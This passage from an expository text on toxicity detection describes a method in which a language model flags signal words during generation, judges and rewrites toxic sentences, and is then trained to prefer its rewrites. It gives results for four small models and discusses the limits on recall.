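The detectors described so far examine finished text. Zhang and colleagues used a cascade while a model was still writing, with the model itself as the second stage. To build a list of signal words, they had the model continue thousands of prompts from ToxiGen and point out the toxic expressions in its own answers. The list consisted of the expressions the model named most often, so each model had a different list.

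As the model then wrote new text, a program compared each new word with the list. The model kept writing unless a word matched, in which case it had to judge whether the sentence was toxic. If it decided the sentence was toxic, it rewrote it and continued from the new version. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the rewritten sentences to the originals. The trained model doesn't need the list when people use it.

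| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 13.7% |

The rates are high because the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic answers. All four models improved more than they did after training on either of two existing sets of rewritten sentences, one of them compiled by people. A list of 50 signal words gave the best balance between results and computing time. Shorter lists triggered fewer checks and so produced fewer training examples.

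The limit on recall applies here too. The model never classified toxic sentences that contained no signal word, so they never became training examples. Zhang and colleagues tested the list by comparing sentences with and without signal words, and those without mostly scored as harmless. But the scores came from Perspective, which is weak on implied hate, and most of the toxicity in ToxiGen is implied. Some of the apparently safe sentences may therefore have been toxic ones that both the list and Perspective missed. The same doubt applies to the falls in the table.
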